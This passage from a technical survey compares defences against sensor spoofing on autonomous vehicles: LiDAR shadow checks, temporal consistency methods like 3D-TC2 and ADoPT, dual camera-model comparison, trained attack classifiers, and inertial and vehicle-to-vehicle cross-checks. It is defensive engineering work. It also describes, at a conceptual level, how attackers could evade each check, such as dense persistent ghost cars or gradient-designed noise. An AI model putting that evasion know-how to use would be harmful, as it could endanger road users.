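Finally, the engineer should run the same attacks with the alarm triggering the vehicle's response and with the alarm switched off, and compare collisions, lane departures and hard braking. The same comparison on drives without attacks shows how many of these events the false alarms cause. Recorded video can't provide either result, because the recorded car doesn't slow down or steer differently when the alarm goes off.

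## Adding checks that do not rely on the model's uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues found that in most injection tests in the *ATLAS* benchmark, at least 20% of the ghost cars an object detector reported had a confidence above 0.7. An alarm that uses only the model's confidence will probably miss those ghosts unless the engineer sets a threshold that also flags many real cars.

A consistency check tests whether the output agrees with physics, earlier frames, another sensor or another model. It is useful if the attacker has to falsify that extra evidence separately. For example, a laser that adds a fake car to the point cloud doesn't change the camera image or the inertial sensor readings, so the attacker would also have to falsify whichever of these the check uses. A check that uses only the point cloud can also make the attack harder, for instance by requiring the attacker to remove the ground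 points behind the fake car, but a more powerful laser may remove them automatically.

### Shadows behind real objects

A LiDAR can't measure the ground behind a solid object, so a real car has an empty region behind it in the point cloud. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) call this region a 3D shadow, and their paper *Shadow-Catcher* uses it to check every box from the object detector. They went through 120 KITTI scenes by hand and found a shadow behind 597 of 607 objects.

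Each false point replaces the real return in the same direction. An attacker limited to 200 points, the most anyone had demonstrated at the time, can therefore remove at most 200 real ones. But a patch of ground two metres square, 5 to 10 metres from KITTI's LiDAR, contains about 860 points, so a nearby ghost leaves many ground points where its shadow should be.

To find where the shadow should be, the software uses similar triangles. For an object of height *h* at distance *d* from a LiDAR mounted at height *H*, the shadow's length is

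$$l = d \cdot \frac{h}{H-h}$$

If the LiDAR is 2 metres above the ground, a car that is 1.5 metres tall and 8 metres away casts a shadow 24 metres long. The software examines only the lowest 20 centimetres of that region, which leaves out overhanging branches and signs. It gives the most weight to points close to the object or along the middle of the shadow, because points near the edges are more likely to come from a slightly misplaced outline.

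In tests with simulated ghost cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 metres ahead, the check detected 94% of the ghosts and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. If these errors were independent, a scene with ten real objects would have at least one false flag about half the time. Many of the false flags occurred when a larger object stood behind the one being checked.

Attackers could also exploit the check by adding points to a real pedestrian's shadow, making the car dismiss the pedestrian as a ghost. Shadow-Catcher therefore has a second classifier that examines how points cluster in a suspicious shadow. For a typical empty shadow, an attacker needed at least 200 points to fool this classifier.

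Checking one object takes 3 to 21 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Checking twenty real cars would take almost 90 milliseconds, but the method is only meant to work within about 10 metres, where there are fewer objects.

The 200-point limit is out of date. Later equipment listed in *ATLAS* has injected 4,200 points or more, compared with the about 2,040 that a real car 5 to 10 metres away reflects in KITTI. A ghost as dense as a real car would also block the ground behind it and so have a convincing shadow. *Shadow-Catcher* accepts that no defence would be viable against an attacker who could match the LiDAR's point density.

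### Objects with no history

A real car 8 metres ahead will normally have been nearby a moment earlier. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) introduces a check based on this principle, called 3D-TC2. A motion-prediction network uses the previous 20 point clouds to predict what each cell of an overhead map will contain next. If the object detector reports a car where the network predicted mostly background, 3D-TC2 flags the car as possibly fake.

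The check detected over 98% of the ghost cars that had fooled the object detector, but only 47% to 57% of ghost pedestrians. For ghost cyclists, the rate was 95% with the PointPillars object detector and 46% with SECOND. The 95% is less impressive because the check would probably flag many real cyclists too. On clean data, the motion network labelled only about 1% of the cells in nearby cyclist boxes as bicycles.

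The reported speed of 41 frames a second also depends on the object detector. The motion network takes 19 milliseconds and the comparison takes another 5. PointPillars runs in parallel with the motion network and takes only 16 milliseconds, so it adds no delay. With SECOND, which takes 50 milliseconds, the total would be about 55 milliseconds, or 18 frames a second. The running times of all three networks come from their own papers, not from measurements on the test computer.

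Cho, Cao and colleagues (*ADoPT*, 2023) argued that boxes are an unreliable basis for such a check, especially for small objects, and compared the points themselves. Their software estimates how each point is moving, with a penalty that keeps neighbouring points moving together. It shifts the points from the last ten frames to where they should be now, merges them with the new point cloud, and groups nearby points into clusters. It then deletes every cluster that contains a point from an earlier frame. Any large cluster that remains may be a ghost, because it matches nothing in those frames.

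Cho and colleagues compared the two methods on dense ghosts of up to 200 points and on sparse ghosts of up to 64, which imitate distant or partly hidden cars. The table gives the percentage of frames flagged:

| Frames | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with SECOND | ADoPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, dense test | 20.7 | 19.6 | 4.5 |
| Dense ghost car | 98.6 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Dense ghost cyclist | 95.0 | 45.8 | 98.3 |
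| Dense ghost pedestrian | 56.9 | 47.5 | 95.2 |
| Clean, sparse test | 16.6 | 16.3 | 9.3 |
| Sparse ghost car | 53.5 | 84.2 | 85.4 |

The detection rates for 3D-TC2 on dense ghosts match those in its own paper, and the attack data came from its developers. The new finding is its false alarm rate. At ten scans a second, a rate of 20% means two false alarms a second. ADoPT did much better on pedestrians and raised far fewer false alarms, but it did slightly worse on dense cars.

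ADoPT's reported results are somewhat optimistic. Cho and colleagues used different clustering settings for dense and sparse ghosts, and apparently chose them using the same detection and false alarm rates they reported. On the road, the kind of ghost can't be predicted, and if a car ran both settings, the false alarm rate could be as high as 13.8%. The method also takes 2.1 seconds per decision, during which a car at 25 m/s travels more than 50 metres. A coarser version takes 0.7 seconds and keeps about 87% of the original accuracy.

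### Ghosts that stay

Both papers tested ghosts that appeared in only one frame. The ghosts in *ATLAS* last for 32 frames, or 3.2 seconds, which Zhang and colleagues think existing equipment can achieve. A ghost that lasts this long leaves points in the stored frames. ADoPT deletes a cluster if it contains even one point from the past, so the ghost might count as unfamiliar only in its first frame. Cho and colleagues suggest removing detected ghosts from the stored frames immediately, but this works only if the first detection succeeds.

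The persistence rule recommended earlier makes this worse. If the alarm requires five suspicious frames in a row, a check that reacts only to a ghost's first frame will never trigger it. The software should instead record that an object appeared without a history and keep flagging it as suspicious until another sensor confirms it.

*ATLAS* suggests that perception models need a separate check even if they already combine several frames, as many do. In one removal attack on a four-frame version of the CenterPoint model, the target went undetected about 47% of the time when only the current frame was attacked, and about 15% of the time when only the other three were. The model uses its memory mainly to refine what it detects in the current frame, so manipulating that frame alone can hide an object that appears in the others.

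Checks based on history have trouble with removed objects too. 3D-TC2 might notice a car that suddenly vanished, but its developers expect it to miss an object that was hidden from the start.

### Comparing two models of the same image

The camera check by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, compares an object detector's boxes with an instance segmentation model's outlines. For one pair of models, the consistency score averaged 0.91 on clean images but fell to 0.10 when the attacker targeted only the object detector.

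The two models are separate but use the same pixels, so a single altered image can still make both fail. A joint attack cut the object detector's average precision from 29.8 to 0.12 and the segmentation model's from 19.8 to 0.37. The two models made different mistakes, which left the consistency score at 0.34, low enough that the check could still detect the attack. When the attacker also tried to make those mistakes agree, the score rose to 0.52, and average precision was 1.2 for the detector and 2.7 for the segmentation model.

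A score for the whole image can also miss an attack on one object. Suppose both models detect the same ten objects, and an attack hides a stop sign from the object detector alone. The detector's nine boxes still match nine of the ten outlines, so the score is 0.95, which is higher than the clean average. An engineer should also check individual mismatches, especially for signs and pedestrians near the car's path.

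Chen and colleagues tried the check on a road with a printed stop sign designed to fool the object detector. The sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still detected it, and the software logged an alert. The result is encouraging, but the test used only one sign, and the paper gives no false alarm rate for the drive. The two models together ran at 20 frames a second. A car that already uses both would only need to add the comparison.

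### Classifiers trained to recognise attacks

Sahu and colleagues' attack detector, AD², needs very little computation. It has 1.1 million parameters and takes 0.16 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor. An engineer could add it to a closed driving system, but its perfect detection score covers only the three simulated attacks in its training data.

The researchers assumed that attackers don't know about AD². They argue that evading it would require sound or electromagnetic patterns too precise to produce reliably outdoors. That seems plausible for the blur and the coloured stripes, but it doesn't apply to the third attack, which adds digital noise to the image. An intruder who could insert that noise could also use the gradient of a copied attack detector to design noise that evades detection.

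Their driving tests also showed that an alarm can miss a damaging attack if it waits for consecutive suspicious frames. Blurring only every eleventh frame, about twice a second, lowered one driving system's score from 100 to 36. A rule that requires five suspicious frames in a row would never detect this, while one that requires three within two seconds could, but it would also need testing on clean drives. The scores come from one route and varied erratically under some of the other attacks, so the exact drop matters less than the finding that occasional bad frames can impair driving.

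### Evidence from other sensors

ISD-SLAM, the defence that Nagata and colleagues developed, compares the movement that the LiDAR data indicates with the movement that inertial sensors and wheel encoders measure, which the laser can't affect:

$$D = w_{\text{ori}}\,E_{\text{orientation}} + w_{\text{speed}}\,E_{\text{speed}}$$

*E*<sub>orientation</sub> measures the disagreement in direction, and *E*<sub>speed</sub> measures the disagreement in speed. The weights add up to 1. If *D* exceeds a threshold, the robot discards the LiDAR position and navigates by its inertial sensors. When the attack ends, the software restarts the LiDAR localization and joins the new path to the old one.

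On two simulated routes, the check had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.97. Nagata and colleagues tuned the weights and threshold on a different route, which makes the result more credible, but they say choosing the weights for an unknown route remains difficult. They tested the attack with a real laser, but the defence only in simulation.

Two of the three localization systems that were attacked indoors already combined LiDAR with inertial data, and the attack still succeeded in nearly every trial. Combining the data produces a single estimate, which false LiDAR points can pull away from the truth. If the software instead keeps two separate estimates, it can compare them and detect when they disagree. An inertial sensor therefore doesn't necessarily protect a robot just because the localization software uses its data.

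A camera can provide separate evidence about LiDAR objects, but when the two sensors disagree, the software must determine which is wrong. Yahia and colleagues note that a mirror can create a plausible LiDAR object with no counterpart in the camera image. A dark car that the camera misses at night produces the same disagreement. Weighting the sensors by their uncertainty doesn't resolve this if the attacked sensor has low uncertainty.

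### Evidence from other vehicles

Nearby cars can also check each other's LiDAR detections. If one car detects a pedestrian at a spot that another car has a clear view of, the second car should detect the pedestrian too. The visibility map of Hallyburton and colleagues could show whether the second car's view is clear. A roadside laser aimed at one car normally creates a false object only in that car's point cloud. A false object created by a mirror also depends on the viewpoint, so a car approaching from another direction might expose it.

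The cars must agree closely on time and position. If a message is 100 milliseconds old, a vehicle moving at 20 m/s has travelled 2 metres since the measurement. An error of 1° in one car's heading shifts the calculated position of an object 50 metres away by almost 0.9 metres. The software has to tolerate such differences, so an attacker could hide a false displacement within that tolerance.

Messages from other cars can also be false. If two cars disagree, the software can't determine from their reports alone which one is wrong. With three cars, it could take the majority, but this fails if the attacker controls two of them or sends messages under several false identities. The check also can't be used when no other cars are nearby. Hallyburton and colleagues tested only their visibility map, not a complete check between vehicles, so their results don't include a detection rate for such a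 check.

### Costs and shared weaknesses

Entropy from a single run takes almost no computation and might respond to an attack that nobody anticipated. A consistency check tests for a particular contradiction, so it is narrower but often easier to interpret. The table shows what each check could add to an uncertainty alarm and which manipulated inputs could evade both.

| Check | Extra cost | Tampering it may reveal | What could defeat it and an uncertainty alarm |
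|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows | 3–21 ms per object | Nearby ghosts with few points | A ghost as dense as a real car |
| Predicted motion | A motion network, about 24 ms | Cars that appear suddenly | A realistic ghost that lasts |
| Point history | 0.7–2.1 s per decision | Sudden ghosts, including small ones | A realistic ghost that lasts |
| Two camera models | A second model, if the car lacks one | Images that affect the models differently | A forged photograph of a real sign |
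| Trained attack classifier | 0.16 ms on a graphics processor | Attacks like those in training | A realistic attack of a new kind |
| LiDAR against inertial sensors | A few calculations per scan | Abrupt position errors | A slow drift |
| Other vehicles | Radio, shared time and position | Attacks on one vehicle's sensors | The same false scene shown to every vehicle |

### When two alarms fail together

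Two alarms that each miss 14% of attacks will both miss about 2% (14% × 14%) only if they fail independently.

Suppose two alarms are tested on 1,000 attacks, of which 900 are crude and 100 are realistic ghosts that last for several seconds. Each alarm misses 5% of the crude attacks and 95% of the realistic ones, or 45 + 95 = 140 attacks (14%). Even if the alarms fail independently within each group, both miss about 2 of the crude attacks and 90 of the realistic ones. The pair therefore misses about 9% of all attacks, not the 2% that multiplying 14% by 14% would give. An attacker who uses only realistic ghosts gets past both alarms about 90% of the time.

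One tampered LiDAR could produce this situation. If the attacker copies a dense recording of a real car and keeps it in place, nothing in the data would make the perception model uncertain. The fake car blocks the ground behind it, so its shadow looks right, and after a few frames it has a track history. A third check that uses the same point cloud might not help much.

False alarms can coincide too. Two independent alarms with false alarm rates of 5% would both go off on 0.25% of clean frames. But if heavy rain triggers both on the same 4% of clean frames, requiring both before braking still leaves a false alarm rate of at least 4%. The requirement also lowers the detection rate, since the car won't brake for an attack that either alarm misses. An engineer should run both alarms on the same attacks and clean drives, and count how often they fail together.

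### Pairings for three kinds of vehicle

For a camera-only car, the most practical combination is an uncertainty alarm and a check that compares the outputs of two camera models object by object. The evidence for the comparison consists of digital attacks on 1,000 driving images and one printed stop sign. Both checks use the same image, so the car also needs to authenticate the camera's data cryptographically, which would stop an intruder on the network from inserting a photograph. A small classifier like AD² could be added to detect known kinds of interference, but nobody has shown that it works on a real car.

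A vehicle with LiDAR can combine an uncertainty score for the whole scene with a motion check like 3D-TC2, which is fast enough to run on every scan. The motion check's false alarm rate is far too high to trigger braking alone, so the vehicle should respond mildly to a lone alarm and brake hard only for objects that a camera or radar confirms. The motion check has been tested only on simulated ghost objects that appear in one frame and have at most 200 points, and no one has measured how well it works together with an uncertainty alarm.

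The choice of LiDAR may matter more than either check. Nagata and colleagues consider sensors that randomise their pulses effective against injected points. For jamming, *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* uses the full waveform, the record of returning light from which the sensor calculates its points. Most commercial LiDARs don't provide this record, so an engineer would have to ask for it before buying.

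For a small robot that navigates by LiDAR, comparing the LiDAR position with inertial sensors and wheel encoders is the best first addition to an uncertainty alarm. The check is cheap, an attacker's laser can't alter the inertial or wheel readings, and the results in simulation are good. The robot can fall back on inertial estimates only for a limited time, because they drift. If the error is 2% of the distance travelled, a robot moving at 1 m/s is off by 0.6 metres after 30 seconds. But a slow robot, unlike a car on a highway, can usually stop before the error becomes dangerous.
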